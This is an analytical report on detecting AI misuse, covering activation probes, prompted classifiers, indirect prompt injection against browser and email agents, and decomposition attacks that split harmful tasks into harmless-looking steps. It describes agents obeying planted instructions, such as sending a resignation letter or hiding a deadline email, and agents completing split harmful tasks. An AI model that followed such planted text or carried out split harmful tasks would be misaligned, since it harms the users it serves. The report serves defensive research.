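In the MultiMax probe, a small neural network converts each token's activations, $a_t$, into a shorter list of numbers, $y_t$. Each of $H$ "heads" scores every token with its own learned weights, $v_h$, and keeps only its highest score. In Google's tests, the averaging probe missed 14% of short attacks and 99% of long ones, while MultiMax missed 0.4% of the long ones.

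However, the highest token score in a prompt can only stay the same or rise as the prompt gets longer. If one harmless token in a million scored high enough to set off the probe, and scores were independent, the chance of a false alarm would be 0.01% for a 100-token prompt and about 59% for a 900,000-token prompt. MultiMax flagged 7.8% of the long harmless inputs, compared with 0.3% of the short coding prompts.

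The team chose a compromise probe, which averages the scores within each window of ten neighbouring tokens and then takes the highest average. Anthropic's probe similarly smooths its scores over 16 tokens, but Google's probe also learns to give some tokens more weight than others. It missed 3% of long attacks and flagged 1.2% of long harmless inputs.

Training on long inputs also works. An attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token in its average, missed 88% of long attacks when trained only on short prompts and 1.3% when trained on long ones too. But this made training 22 times as expensive, so combining the scores in a better way was cheaper.

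The team also automated part of the design work with AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program, building on the best-scoring versions. AlphaEvolve tried about 2,500 probe designs and independently found ones that take a maximum. Its final design performed about as well as the team's own.

### How accurate the detectors were

The prompted detectors were three general models, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, Flash and Pro, in increasing order of capability. Each received the same instructions and returned a verdict. The table gives each detector's error rates in percent.

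| | Averaging probe | MultiMax probe | Chosen probe | Flash Lite | Flash | Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmless prompts flagged** | | | | | | |
| Short coding requests | 1.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Short security questions | 11.4 | 4.7 | 6.7 | 25.5 | 14.1 | 6.7 |
| Security conversations | 8.2 | 3.3 | 11.5 | 14.8 | 19.7 | 13.1 |
| Very long inputs | 0.5 | 7.8 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
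| **Attacks missed** | | | | | | |
| Short requests | 13.7 | 15.3 | 8.6 | 11.4 | 8.6 | 16.0 |
| Escalating conversations | 63.3 | 30.5 | 26.3 | 27.4 | 13.5 | 20.9 |
| Very long inputs | 99.1 | 0.4 | 3.0 | 55.4 | 6.1 | 13.4 |
| Known jailbreaks | 70.5 | 5.2 | 2.4 | 10.6 | 8.7 | 10.6 |
| Automated red-teaming | 47.6 | 44.8 | 42.5 | 41.8 | 20.7 | 33.9 |
| **Weighted error** | 6.18 | 5.35 | 2.64 | 3.71 | 2.04 | 2.21 |

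The weighted error combines the other rows. Because attacks are rare, the team weighted false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks and 25 times as heavily as false alarms on hard negatives.

By this measure, the chosen probe did better than Flash Lite and slightly worse than Flash and Pro. The paper's first figure describes the probes as better than language models, but that isn't true of the chosen probe here. No detector was best at everything. The probe raised fewer false alarms than Flash on security questions and caught more known jailbreaks, while Flash caught many more escalating conversations and rewritten attacks. Flash Lite, also a prompted model, missed more than half of the attacks in long inputs.

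The small differences in weighted error aren't reliable. The team's 95% intervals are wide and often overlap. For probes, the intervals reflect how much results vary with the random numbers that training starts from, whereas for prompted models they reflect the limited number of test prompts. Some test sets were small. The false positive rates for security conversations are all multiples of 1/61, which suggests there were only 61 of them. If so, the gap between the chosen probe and Flash amounts to five conversations.

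The ranking also depends on the weights. Kramár and colleagues had earlier given missed attacks a fifth of their final weight. With those earlier weights, the chosen probe had an error of 0.88%, lower than Pro's 0.94% and Flash's 1.32%. This is partly because a probe produces a score, so the team could adjust its threshold to suit the weights, whereas the prompted models gave only a verdict. The adjustment reduced the probe's false positive rate on short coding requests from 0.7% to 0.2%, but raised the share of short attacks it missed from 8.6% to 16.7%.

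Even 0.2% would be a high rate for a detector that blocked requests by itself. It is four times the 0.05% that Anthropic reported for its final system, though the comparison slightly favors Anthropic's system because coding requests are easier to confuse with cyberattacks than most traffic.

To see whether better instructions would help the prompted models, the team wrote eight more prompts, some very short and others with added guidance on cases the detectors had got wrong. None brought a significant improvement, and the prompts that caught more attacks also flagged more harmless requests.

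The prompt can still matter. Pramod and colleagues asked the same model two different questions about agents' conversations. When they asked it to judge the intent of the tasks, its AUC on prompt injections was 0.52. (AUC is the area under the curve of detection rate against false positive rate, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.) When they asked it to judge what the assistant was doing, its AUC rose to 0.985. Google's prompts all asked about cyber misuse in the user's input, so rewording them changed the task less.

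### Asking the language model only when the probe is unsure

Kramár and colleagues point out that running a prompted detector on everything could double the cost of a service if its model is similar in size to the one it protects. They reduced the expense with a cascade that has two thresholds, $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$:

$$\text{verdict} = \begin{cases} \text{harmless} & \text{if } f_p \le \tau_1 \\ \text{the language model's verdict} & \text{if } \tau_1 < f_p < \tau_2 \\ \text{harmful} & \text{if } f_p \ge \tau_2 \end{cases}$$

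Here $f_p$ is the probe's score. With thresholds of −2 and 3, the probe would clear a prompt that scored −4, flag one that scored 5, and send one that scored 1 to the language model. In Anthropic's cascade, by contrast, the second stage examines everything the probe flags.

The team's method for choosing the thresholds starts by sending every prompt to the language model. It then reassigns prompts to the probe from both ends of the score range, each time choosing the end that adds the least error per call saved. Sometimes this lowers the error, because the probe correctly classifies a prompt that the language model gets wrong.

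Combining the probe with Flash in a cascade gave a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. The cascade used Flash about 8% of the time according to the paper's main figure, though an appendix gives about 3%. For the error to fall, the probe must have made fewer serious mistakes than Flash on the prompts it didn't pass to Flash, even though Flash was more accurate overall. This is a good reason to combine a trained detector with a prompted one, but the evidence for greater accuracy is weaker than the evidence for lower cost, because the intervals overlap here too and the team chose the best cascade using the test results, which tends to make it look better than it is.

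Using a more capable model for the second stage didn't help. Flash gave better results than Pro at every level of spending, even though the team left out the cost of Pro's reasoning before each verdict.

### What the probes didn't solve

Google has put misuse probes into the public versions of Gemini, and Kramár and colleagues say their findings informed that work. They acknowledge that they studied only what users send to the model, so they don't know how well their methods would detect a harmful answer while the model is writing it. They also acknowledge that their probes read a single layer of the model and that they didn't compare these with probes that read every layer, such as Anthropic's.

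The probes also didn't fully solve jailbreaks and multi-turn attacks. The chosen probe missed about a quarter of the escalating conversations and more than 40% of the rewritten attacks. The team concludes that its techniques don't significantly reduce the success of adaptive attackers, and cites research suggesting that doing so may be extremely difficult or impossible. The probes are therefore useful for screening a lot of traffic inexpensively, but Google would still need other defences, such as measures against users who repeatedly try to get past them.

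### How much of the benefit comes from training

Unlike a prompted model, a probe learns from labelled examples and reads the protected model's activations. Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, tried to separate the effects of these two differences. They trained detectors to predict whether a model had changed its answer because of something inserted into the conversation, such as a hint from the user.

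Across four open models, the trained detectors reached AUCs of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.64 to 0.80 for the same models without that training. The researchers also trained detectors on the same text in a different format, so that they no longer had the activations behind the original answer. These detectors scored 0.95 to 0.97. Training on examples therefore accounted for most of the gain, and access to the original activations added a little.

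The detectors were small sets of extra weights spread through the model, which are more powerful than Google's probes, and the task wasn't detecting misuse. But the result suggests that a probe's main advantage over a trained classifier that reads only text may be that it uses less compute.

Developers can also combine prompting and training in one detector. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) describes a probe that reads the model's activations after the system has added a short instruction to the end of the user's message. The system discards the instruction afterwards. The probe reuses the model's processing of the message, so the system doesn't need to run a separate classifier. The paper cites earlier work by Tillman and Mossing in which adding a description of the task helped probes perform better on data unlike their training data.

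### Detectors that read a policy at run time

Google's prompted detectors were general models, whereas OpenAI trained gpt-oss-safeguard specifically to apply whatever policy it receives. The model writes out its reasoning about the policy before giving a verdict. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard*, written with the nonprofit ROOST, gives advice on the wording and length of these policies.

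OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports a test in which the models applied several policies to each text at once and got credit only if they were right about every policy. For example, with five policies and independent errors, a model that was right 86% of the time on each policy would score only 47%.

| Model | Texts classified correctly under every policy |
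|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal Safety Reasoner | 52.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 43.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b, without the safety training | 32.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b, without the safety training | 32.1% |

Training raised the two gpt-oss models' scores by about 14 and 12 percentage points, so a model that is given its policy at run time still benefits a lot from being trained to classify. The trained models also scored slightly higher than GPT-5, a larger general model, but slightly lower on ToxicChat, a public set of messages to a chatbot.

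OpenAI concedes that ordinary classifiers can still do better when trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labelled examples, about ten times as many as Google's probes had. To limit the delay and expense of its Safety Reasoner, OpenAI uses smaller classifiers to choose which content it examines, and sometimes runs it after the user has received an answer. Even so, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly*, OpenAI has devoted up to 16% of its total computing power to safety reasoning in some recent launches.

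The model's written reasoning helps a reviewer understand why it flagged something, but OpenAI warns that the reasoning can contain invented material that doesn't reflect the policy the model was supposed to apply.

Independent comparisons are harder to interpret. *SafePro* (2026), a test of whether AI agents accept unsafe professional tasks, compared OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20b with Qwen3Guard, a trained guard model whose policy is fixed. OpenAI's model was much more accurate, but general models prompted to act as judges were much more accurate than either, which is the opposite of OpenAI's result with several policies. *SafePro* suggests that the specialised models lack the professional knowledge needed to recognise an unsafe instruction. A small model trained to classify may therefore do well on familiar categories of harmful content and badly where only an expert would recognise the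 harm.

The *SafePro* researchers also wrote a policy for gpt-oss-safeguard to match their own definition of unsafe tasks, and Qwen3Guard couldn't use that policy. Reading a policy at run time is a real advantage, but it means that part of the gap between the two models reflects the policy. The *AprielGuard* (2025) researchers also had to write their own policy because OpenAI supplies no default, and another team might get a different score from the same model. Trained guard models are hard to compare too, because they use different lists of harms. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) couldn't score several of them against its own classifiers for this reason.

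*Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) argues that a fair comparison requires training the competing classifiers on the same data. It also finds existing guard models unreliable on new tasks without further training. A company choosing a detector would therefore learn more from testing candidates on its own traffic than from published rankings.

### Learning a new attack from a few examples

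A trained detector, unlike one that reads a policy, needs examples of a new attack, but it may need only a few. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (2025) tested two detectors that read the internal activations of models that accept both images and text. Neither could detect an unfamiliar kind of multi-turn attack before training on examples of it. After training on 5 to 10 examples, both did much better and remained precise on familiar attacks. The test used only 100 conversations, so it doesn't show how the detectors would perform on the full range of such attacks.

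Ordinary traffic can make up for some of the shortage of attack examples. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) found that a probe can learn from very few positive examples if it also has plenty of negative ones, which any large service can supply from its ordinary traffic. One of the tasks was detecting spam, which the researchers acknowledge is a simple concept for a modern language model. They also had a language model write more examples of spam, but some were nearly identical, so they may add less variety than their number suggests.

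Cyber misuse is harder to learn to detect. Google's probes learned from 41 examples of multi-turn attacks, several times as many as the image-model detectors needed, but the chosen probe still missed 26% of the multi-turn attacks in the test.

Retraining can work very well once a company knows which threat it needs to detect. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a commercial detector that its operators retrain whenever a new threat appears. Its score on one category of misinformation rose from 21.56 to 98.98 out of 100 within two rounds of retraining. It also scored between 92 and 97 on three published kinds of jailbreak that it had never trained on.

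The same paper tested *AdaptiveGuard* (2025), which tries to find new threats automatically by looking for prompts unlike those in its training data. It then uses those prompts to update a small part of its classifier. It did nearly as well on the jailbreaks, which look unusual, but scored only 18.80 on the misinformation because those prompts looked ordinary and the system never selected them for training.

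## Detecting instructions hidden in what an agent reads

AdaptiveGuard missed the misinformation prompts because they looked ordinary, and prompt injections often look ordinary too. In a jailbreak, the user wants something the developer forbids, so a detector can look for the forbidden subject or for attempts to disguise it. In a prompt injection, the user is innocent and the attacker writes only the data, such as an email that the user's agent opens. The attacker may plant an instruction to forward a message, which is a problem only because it didn't come from the user.

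*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) points out that even a perfectly safe model could follow a planted instruction. A detector trained to recognise questions about nerve agents or requests for hacking tools is not trained to flag an ordinary request such as "forward this message".

### Judging where an instruction came from and whether it fits

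A detector can't flag every instruction it finds in the data, because some are legitimate. Emails contain requests to reply by Friday, and software projects come with installation steps that the user may want the agent to follow. The detector has to determine whether the user gave the instruction and, if not, whether following it serves the user's request.

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) gives an example from tests of Atlas, a browser with a built-in agent. A user asks the agent to draft an out-of-office reply. While working through the inbox, the agent opens an email containing planted instructions. It follows them and sends the user's chief executive a resignation letter instead of writing the out-of-office reply.

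Google DeepMind tested two prompted classifiers that could catch this. One receives the retrieved data and the agent's response, and judges whether the response follows instructions in the data. The other receives the user's request and the response, but not the data, and judges whether the response is plausible given the request. The first should flag the resignation because it follows an instruction in the email, and the second because someone who wants an out-of-office reply probably doesn't want to resign. An attacker also has a harder time misleading the second classifier because it doesn't see the data, although the agent's response may still contain some of the attacker's text.

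A detector that checks whether an agent's action fits the user's request works less well when the harmful action resembles the task. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that a user has asked to check for urgent emails. A planted instruction makes the agent mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. Marking emails as read is a normal part of sorting an inbox, so the detector might allow it.

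Vague requests have a similar effect. If a user tells an agent to read his email and do whatever is necessary, almost any action fits the request. OpenAI advises users to give specific instructions because broad ones make it easier for hidden text to influence the agent. Specific instructions should also make hidden instructions easier to detect.

The user is unlikely to notice the attack himself. In the deadline example, he receives a normal-looking summary with one email missing. He could look through the record of the agent's actions, but Dziemian and colleagues argue that these records are too long and complicated for people to check effectively.

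### What happens when a detector flags something

In November 2025, Anthropic said it protects its Claude browser agent with classifiers that scan all untrusted content entering the model's context, including hidden text, manipulated images and deceptive buttons. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, the task continues after a flag, but the system warns Claude to treat the content with suspicion and, if necessary, check with the user before acting.

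Warning the model instead of stopping its work makes sense when most flags are false. Suppose an agent reads 500 harmless pages and emails a day, and the detector wrongly flags one in 1,000. If errors are independent, the detector will raise at least one false alarm on about 39% of days. Stopping work that often would be irritating, but a warning causes little disruption if the model then correctly treats the page as harmless. The disadvantage is that the model the attacker is trying to mislead still makes the final decision.

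In 2026 Anthropic added a classifier that checks actions before Claude takes them. It compares each action, such as entering text into a page, with the user's original request and blocks the action if they don't match. Anthropic calls the combination of this classifier and probes on incoming content "auto mode".

Anthropic argues in its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 that an attack has to defeat both layers independently. If the probes missed 30% of attacks and the action classifier missed 5%, only 1.5% would get past both, provided their errors were independent. But a planted instruction that looks like a natural part of the user's task could get past both, so the real figure might be higher.

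In Google's tests, a classifier's flag counted as stopping the attack. Google's researchers also trained Gemini 2.5 to recognise planted instructions without a separate detector. When Gemini recognised them, it carried on with the user's original request, and in one example it also warned the user about the attack.

OpenAI says less about detection in Atlas. Its post mentions safety instructions in the model's context and monitoring, but not what the monitoring covers or what happens when it flags something. Atlas asks the user to confirm certain consequential actions, such as making a purchase or sending an email. The type of action triggers this confirmation, so it can work even when no detector has noticed an attack.

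### Using automated attackers to produce training data

All three companies use AI to find prompt injections before outsiders do. Google's automated attackers wrote injections, tried them on Gemini and refined them. Google then used another model to turn the successful ones into thousands of varied examples.

The researchers also needed examples of good responses, which they generated by adding a warning to Gemini's prompt. They then used the classifier that compares a response with the user's request to keep only the responses that ignored the planted instruction and did what the user had asked. A detector can therefore help protect a model by helping to train it, even if the detector never runs in the finished product.

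OpenAI used reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its successes and failures, to train a language model to attack its Atlas agent. The attacking model can test an injection in a simulation before settling on it, and it receives a record of what the agent did and how it reasoned. OpenAI hides this reasoning from outsiders, so its own attacker has an advantage over them. OpenAI then trains the agent on the attacks that still succeed and uses records of those attacks to improve its monitoring. In December 2025 it released an agent trained this way to all Atlas users, but it published no success rates, so outsiders can't tell how much the training helped.

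Anthropic trains both Claude and the probes on successful attacks, which it collects from its own automated attackers, outside red-teamers and monitoring of real use.

Google's results show that testing a model on old attacks can make it look more secure than it is. Shi and colleagues first tested Gemini 2.5 on 1,799 prompts containing injections developed against Gemini 2.0. The attacks succeeded 92% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 18% of the time against Gemini 2.5. They then used three automated attackers to develop new injections against Gemini 2.5, and the best attacker extracted a passport number in 94.6% of simulated conversations.

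The training helped against most of the new attacks. Averaged over the three attackers and two tasks, the best injection's success rate fell from 89% on Gemini 2.0 to 42% on Gemini 2.5. The smallest drop was from 100% to 94.6%, on a task involving calendar events, which the training data had left out. These tests covered the model without the additional safeguards in Google's products.

Adding a simple warning telling Gemini not to reveal the user's private information reduced the 94.6% to 6.2%. The warning could also prevent useful work that requires sharing such information, such as giving a passport number to an airline. The researchers caution that the warning and the classifiers probably work better on this simple test than against more complicated attacks, in which an agent might take several harmful steps.

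In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) found that adaptive attackers could get past 12 published defences, most of them more than 90% of the time.

### One attempt and a hundred

A low success rate per attempt may give little protection against someone who can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is:

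$$P = 1 - (1 - p)^n$$

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in 10 attempts and about a 63% chance in 100 attempts ($1 - 0.99^{100}$).

In practice the chance rises more slowly. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results from a benchmark by Gray Swan, a security company, in which strong attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time on the first attempt. Independent attempts would have raised this to 38% after 10 attempts and 99% after 100. The actual figures were 33.6% and 63%. (That the last figure matches the worked example is a coincidence.)

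The gap probably arises because some situations are much easier to attack than others. In one of Anthropic's tests, an automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios in which Claude Opus 5 operated a computer through its screen. About 15 of the 2,800 attempts succeeded, all in the same scenario. The overall success rate of 0.54% is therefore an average of about 7.5% in that scenario and zero in the other 13.

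The success rate that matters depends on the attack. For an attacker who wants one executive's email, it is the chance of succeeding at least once against that person's agent. An attacker who plants an instruction on a public web page may not care whose agent reads it, so even a very low success rate per attempt can lead to a lot of harm. If 100,000 agents read the page and each has a 1% chance of following the instruction, the attacker can expect about 1,000 victims, whether or not the attempts are independent.

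Repeated attempts are usually easier in tests than in practice. An outside attacker may not know what the agent has been doing or what tools it has, and each failed attempt gives the defender another chance to notice.

### Test results from 2026

Dziemian and colleagues describe a public competition that Gray Swan ran with the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers. The 464 participants attempted about 272,000 attacks on 13 models in 41 scenarios, which covered coding, operating a computer and using other tools. For most scenarios, a program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model checked whether the agent's final response concealed it.

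Participants succeeded in 8,648 attempts, about 3% of the total. Every model was vulnerable, with success rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants could see the preceding conversation and knew exactly what action they had to cause, so the researchers treat the results as an upper limit on how vulnerable the agents are to single-turn attacks. The results don't measure how often such attacks happen. Participants' skill varied a lot, and a few of them produced a large share of the successes.

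Gray Swan later built a benchmark from 28 new scenarios, which Anthropic used to compare its models with other companies' models. An attacker had a 0.2% chance of succeeding against Claude Opus 5 on one attempt and a 2.0% chance within 15 attempts. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the figures were 3.1% and 20.0%. Anthropic has an interest in the result, but it tested Claude without additional safeguards, while the other models may have had some.

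The system card also reports how much protection Anthropic's safeguards added. The table gives results for two models using extended thinking, meaning they reasoned at length before acting.

| Test | Model | Successful attempts, without and with safeguards | Scenarios with a success, without and with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, 200 attempts per scenario | Opus 4.8 | 7.03%, 2.09% | 23 and 15 of 40 |
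| | Opus 5 | 0.56%, 0.18% | 13 and 4 of 40 |
| Operating a computer, 200 attempts per scenario | Opus 4.8 | 7.14%, 5.11% | 7 and 8 of 14 |
| | Opus 5 | 0.54%, 0.25% | 1 and 1 of 14 |
| Browsing, 10 attempts per scenario | Opus 4.8 | 31.5%, 0.08% | 81 and 1 of 129 |
| | Opus 5 | 3.70%, 0% | 11 and 0 of 129 |

In the first two tests, the safeguards were probes that scanned incoming content. They blocked a useful share of attacks but left many of the same scenarios vulnerable. The browsing test used auto mode, which also checks actions, and almost no attacks succeeded. This suggests that comparing an action with the user's request adds a lot of protection, but the browsing test also used different scenarios and far fewer attempts. Anthropic doesn't report how the action classifier performs without the probes.

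The zero for Opus 5 is also uncertain. If attacks could succeed in 2.3% of similar scenarios, a test of 129 scenarios would still find no successes about 5% of the time. The card doesn't say whether the professional red-teamers who supplied the attacks could practise against auto mode.

An earlier Anthropic result went out of date within months. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that its improved safeguards reduced the attack success rate against Opus 4.5 from 8.0% to 1.4%, a cut of more than 80%. The attacks came from an automated attacker that combined known techniques and had 100 attempts in each environment. Anthropic later tested the same model on stronger attacks from professional red-teamers. Anthropic reports that these succeeded 17.6% of the time without safeguards and 16.7% with the best safeguards available in November 2025, a cut of about 5%.

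Anthropic changed its grading method and turned on extended thinking between the two tests, so the 8.0% and 17.6% results aren't directly comparable. But the second test was run with and without safeguards under the same conditions, and the safeguards made little difference.

Models have also become harder to attack. The technology news site VentureBeat reported that an attacker with 200 attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, in 78.6% of cases when the model operated a computer through its screen, and in 57.1% with safeguards. These percentages match 11 and 8 out of 14, the number of scenarios in Anthropic's July test. Opus 5 failed in only one scenario in that test. If the scenarios and attacker were similar, that is a large improvement in five months.

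More capable models aren't necessarily better at resisting hidden instructions. Shi and colleagues found that models that follow instructions better can be easier to attack, presumably because they also follow the attacker's instructions better. In Anthropic's browsing test without safeguards, attacks succeeded 29.7% of the time against Claude Mythos 5 and 0.93% against Claude Sonnet 5.

Companies are still hard to compare because they publish such different amounts. VentureBeat found that, in spring 2026, Anthropic published results for four kinds of agent task and OpenAI published a single score for connections to outside services, while Google's documents for its Gemini 3 models included no such results. In its two posts about its browser agent, Anthropic doesn't report how often its detectors flag harmless pages or block actions the user wanted. Without those figures, it's hard to judge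 how much auto mode disrupts users' legitimate work to keep attack success rates low.

### Limiting what an agent can do

Restricting an agent's permissions can limit the damage from attacks that a detector misses, including completely new ones. If an agent can read email but can't send messages or pass on data in any other way, a planted instruction can't make it forward the user's correspondence. OpenAI's Atlas browser has a "logged-out mode", in which the agent browses without access to the user's accounts. An attacker may still mislead the agent in this mode, but can't use it to send email from those accounts.

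Developers can also separate permissions that are dangerous together. Anthropic notes that injections are especially dangerous when an agent can both read private data and act on the user's behalf. A company could have one agent summarize incoming invoices and another make payments from a list that an employee has approved. Text hidden in an invoice might corrupt the first agent's summary, but it wouldn't reach the agent that makes payments.

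Limiting an agent's permissions makes it less useful. An agent that is logged out can't answer the user's email or change a hotel booking. Permission limits also can't prevent misuse of the permissions that remain. An agent that sorts email needs permission to mark messages as read, and an attacker can use that permission to hide a deadline. Even an agent that can only read may give the user a false summary. A detector has a chance of catching these attacks because it can take the user's request into account.

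Restricting an agent to approved websites has a similar weakness. Companies can do this with Claude's browser agent, and it keeps the agent away from pages an attacker controls. But an approved email service still delivers messages from strangers, which can contain planted instructions.

Asking the user to confirm an action helps because the user knows things a detector doesn't. A user asked to confirm a resignation email, for example, knows whether he wants to resign. Fortune (2025) describes OpenAI's "Watch Mode" as a way to keep users aware and in control when the agent works on sensitive sites. Confirmation works best for rare, important actions that the user can easily understand. It works less well when the requests are routine interruptions or when the harmful action looks normal, such as marking 30 emails as read when one of them is about a deadline.

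People also stop paying attention to approval prompts. Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (2026) quotes security researcher Gal Weizman on prompts that ask developers whether they trust a project. He says that refusing makes the tool unusable, so "everyone just hits 'Trust'" and the prompt gives no protection. His claim is about coding tools and isn't a measurement of user behavior, but an agent that asks for approval every few seconds would probably have the same problem.

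Anthropic's browser agent used to need the user's approval for every action. The action classifier now approves actions it classifies as safe, although users can switch this off. This spares users many requests that they might have approved without reading, but makes them rely more on the classifier. If it wrongly approves a payment, the user may not find out until the money has gone.

Shi and colleagues recommend combining training with protections outside the model. They cite CaMeL, a design that treats the model as untrusted and is meant to prevent injections through the structure of the surrounding system. Detectors would still be useful in such a system because they can supply examples for training and alert the developer to new attacks, including any that a permission limit stops without anyone noticing.

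For actions that are hard to undo, such as large payments, a strict limit or a confirmation that the user will actually read is safer than a detector. Detection is more useful for the hundreds of small actions in an ordinary task, because asking the user to confirm each one would defeat the purpose of having an agent.

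## Detecting harmful tasks split into harmless-looking steps

Comparing an agent's actions with the user's request can reveal an attack only if the user is honest. In a decomposition attack, the user is the attacker, so every action the agent takes fits the request. The detector has to evaluate what the steps would accomplish together.

### When no single step is suspicious

Suppose a detector gives each request $q$ a suspicion score $s(q)$ and flags anything that scores at or above a threshold $\theta$. A decomposition attack with $k$ steps gets past the detector if:

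$$s(q_i) < \theta \ \text{ for every } i, \qquad \text{although} \quad s(q_1, q_2, \ldots, q_k) \ge \theta$$

For example, a company's AI office assistant is not allowed to reveal who is about to be made redundant. An employee asks it for next quarter's draft seating plan on Monday, a list of laptops due for return on Wednesday and a team's budget on Friday. A detector that scores each request separately and flags scores above 0.5 might give them 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2, so it would flag none of them. A detector that received all three together might score them 0.7, because someone with all three documents can work out who is losing their job.

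Lowering the threshold to 0.1 wouldn't help, because the detector would then flag everyone who asks for a seating plan. Adding up each user's scores doesn't work either, because an office manager who sends 50 harmless requests scoring 0.02 each would reach a total of 1. The detector has to judge what someone could do with the answers combined. It can still be wrong, since a facilities manager may have a good reason to want all three documents.

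### How agents respond to whole and split tasks

*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026) introduced DecompBench, a set of 253 harmful tasks for agents that work with databases, file storage, code repositories and messaging. The tasks are based on 101 hand-written "seeds" in eight categories, including data theft, financial crime and evidence tampering. Each seed is a diagram of abstract steps that shows which ones depend on the results of others. The researchers filled in the diagrams with different concrete actions, had a language model describe the resulting tasks, and checked them by hand. They used another model call to split each task into three to nine steps, six on average.

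The researchers gave seven agents every task both whole and split into steps. They erased the conversation after each step, as if the next step came from a new account, so an agent could build on earlier work only through the files and records it had left. An attack counted as successful only if it passed every check on the result. Programs ran about three quarters of these checks without a language model.

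| Agent | Refused, whole task | Refused, split task | Attack succeeded, whole task | Attack succeeded, split task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 88.3% | 5.7% | 0% | 68.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.4% | 6.2% | 0% | 68.1% |
| GPT-5 | 92.9% | 9.1% | 0% | 64.4% |
| GLM-5.3 | 89.7% | 5.5% | 2.8% | 53.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.7% | 16.6% | 0% | 48.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.4% | 14.6% | 0% | 42.7% |
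| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 23.8% | 1.8% | 15.7% | 32.0% |

A split task counts as refused if the agent refused any step, so the refusal rate per step is even lower. If Claude Opus 5 refused each step independently, a rate of about 2.6% per step would produce the 14.6% in the table.

GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 refused split tasks two to three times as often as GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, and they completed fewer. Refusals account for only 32% of GPT-5.6 Sol's failures and 26% of Claude Opus 5's. In the rest, the agent attempted the task but made a mistake, so the lower completion rates are weak evidence that newer models are learning to recognise split tasks. After reading the records, Kothamasu and colleagues attributed these models' lower success to overthinking. An attacker who noticed such a mistake could presumably try the step again.

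The researchers also gave the whole tasks to a small Llama model altered to stop it refusing. It refused none of them but also completed none, so the tasks require a capable agent. But the test didn't cover the separate steps. A weak model might manage some of these, and an attacker wouldn't need to send those steps to a monitored service.

### How guard models label single steps

Kothamasu and colleagues also gave three guard models all 1,522 steps, one at a time and without the rest of the task. Meta's Llama Guard 4 labelled 97.3% of the steps harmless, IBM's Granite Guardian 4.1 labelled 97.0%, and Qwen3Guard labelled 96.5%.

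If each step has a 3% chance of a flag, and flags are independent, the chance of at least one flag in a six-step task is:

$$1 - 0.97^6 \approx 17\%$$

The figure is about 24% for the longest tasks, which have nine steps. The true figures are probably lower, because a few badly disguised tasks may account for many of the flags.

The researchers don't report how often the guard models flag similar steps from harmless tasks, so even 17% may overstate how useful the models are here. If they flag 3% of those steps, they would also flag at least one step in 17% of harmless six-step tasks, and a flag would not help a reviewer tell harmful tasks from harmless ones.

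The guard models flagged few of the steps because the researchers designed the steps to look harmless, and ran the guard models to confirm that they did. A person who labelled 150 of the steps agreed with each guard model at least 94% of the time, so a more accurate guard model probably wouldn't catch many more.

### Judging the accumulated steps

In 2025, Chen and colleagues proposed "lightweight sequential monitors", prompted classifiers that judge all of a user's requests so far instead of only the latest one. They tested the monitors on DecomposedHarm, a dataset they made by splitting harmful agent tasks into steps and having people check the results.

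In 2026, Pramod and colleagues reused both the prompts and the data. Each time a new user message or tool result arrives, the monitor receives the accumulated list and returns a probability that it is malicious. The simplest prompt contains only an instruction to return that probability. Other versions add a list of harmful categories or worked examples, or have the monitor write down up to five hypotheses about the user's goal and how likely each is to be harmful.

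To compare these monitors with others, Pramod and colleagues turned 582 harmful and 583 harmless sequences into full conversations with a simulated agent. They chose thresholds at which each monitor flagged no more than 10% of the harmless conversations. The table gives results for monitors running on Gemma 4 26B, a mid-sized open model from Google.

| What the monitor judges | Attacks flagged at any point | First flag came at the right time |
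|---|---|---|
| The agent's latest message alone | 78.4% | 33.4% |
| The user's requests and tool results so far (simplest prompt from Chen and colleagues) | 94.4% | 13.6% |
| The intent of the whole conversation so far | 95.6% | 16.6% |
| The agent's latest action, given the conversation so far | 94.3% | 43.3% |
| Quotations that another model call picked from the conversation | 93.2% | 49.5% |

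Judging the whole conversation reduced the share of missed attacks from about 22% to about 4%. This is good evidence that a language model can recognise a split task when it receives all the steps.

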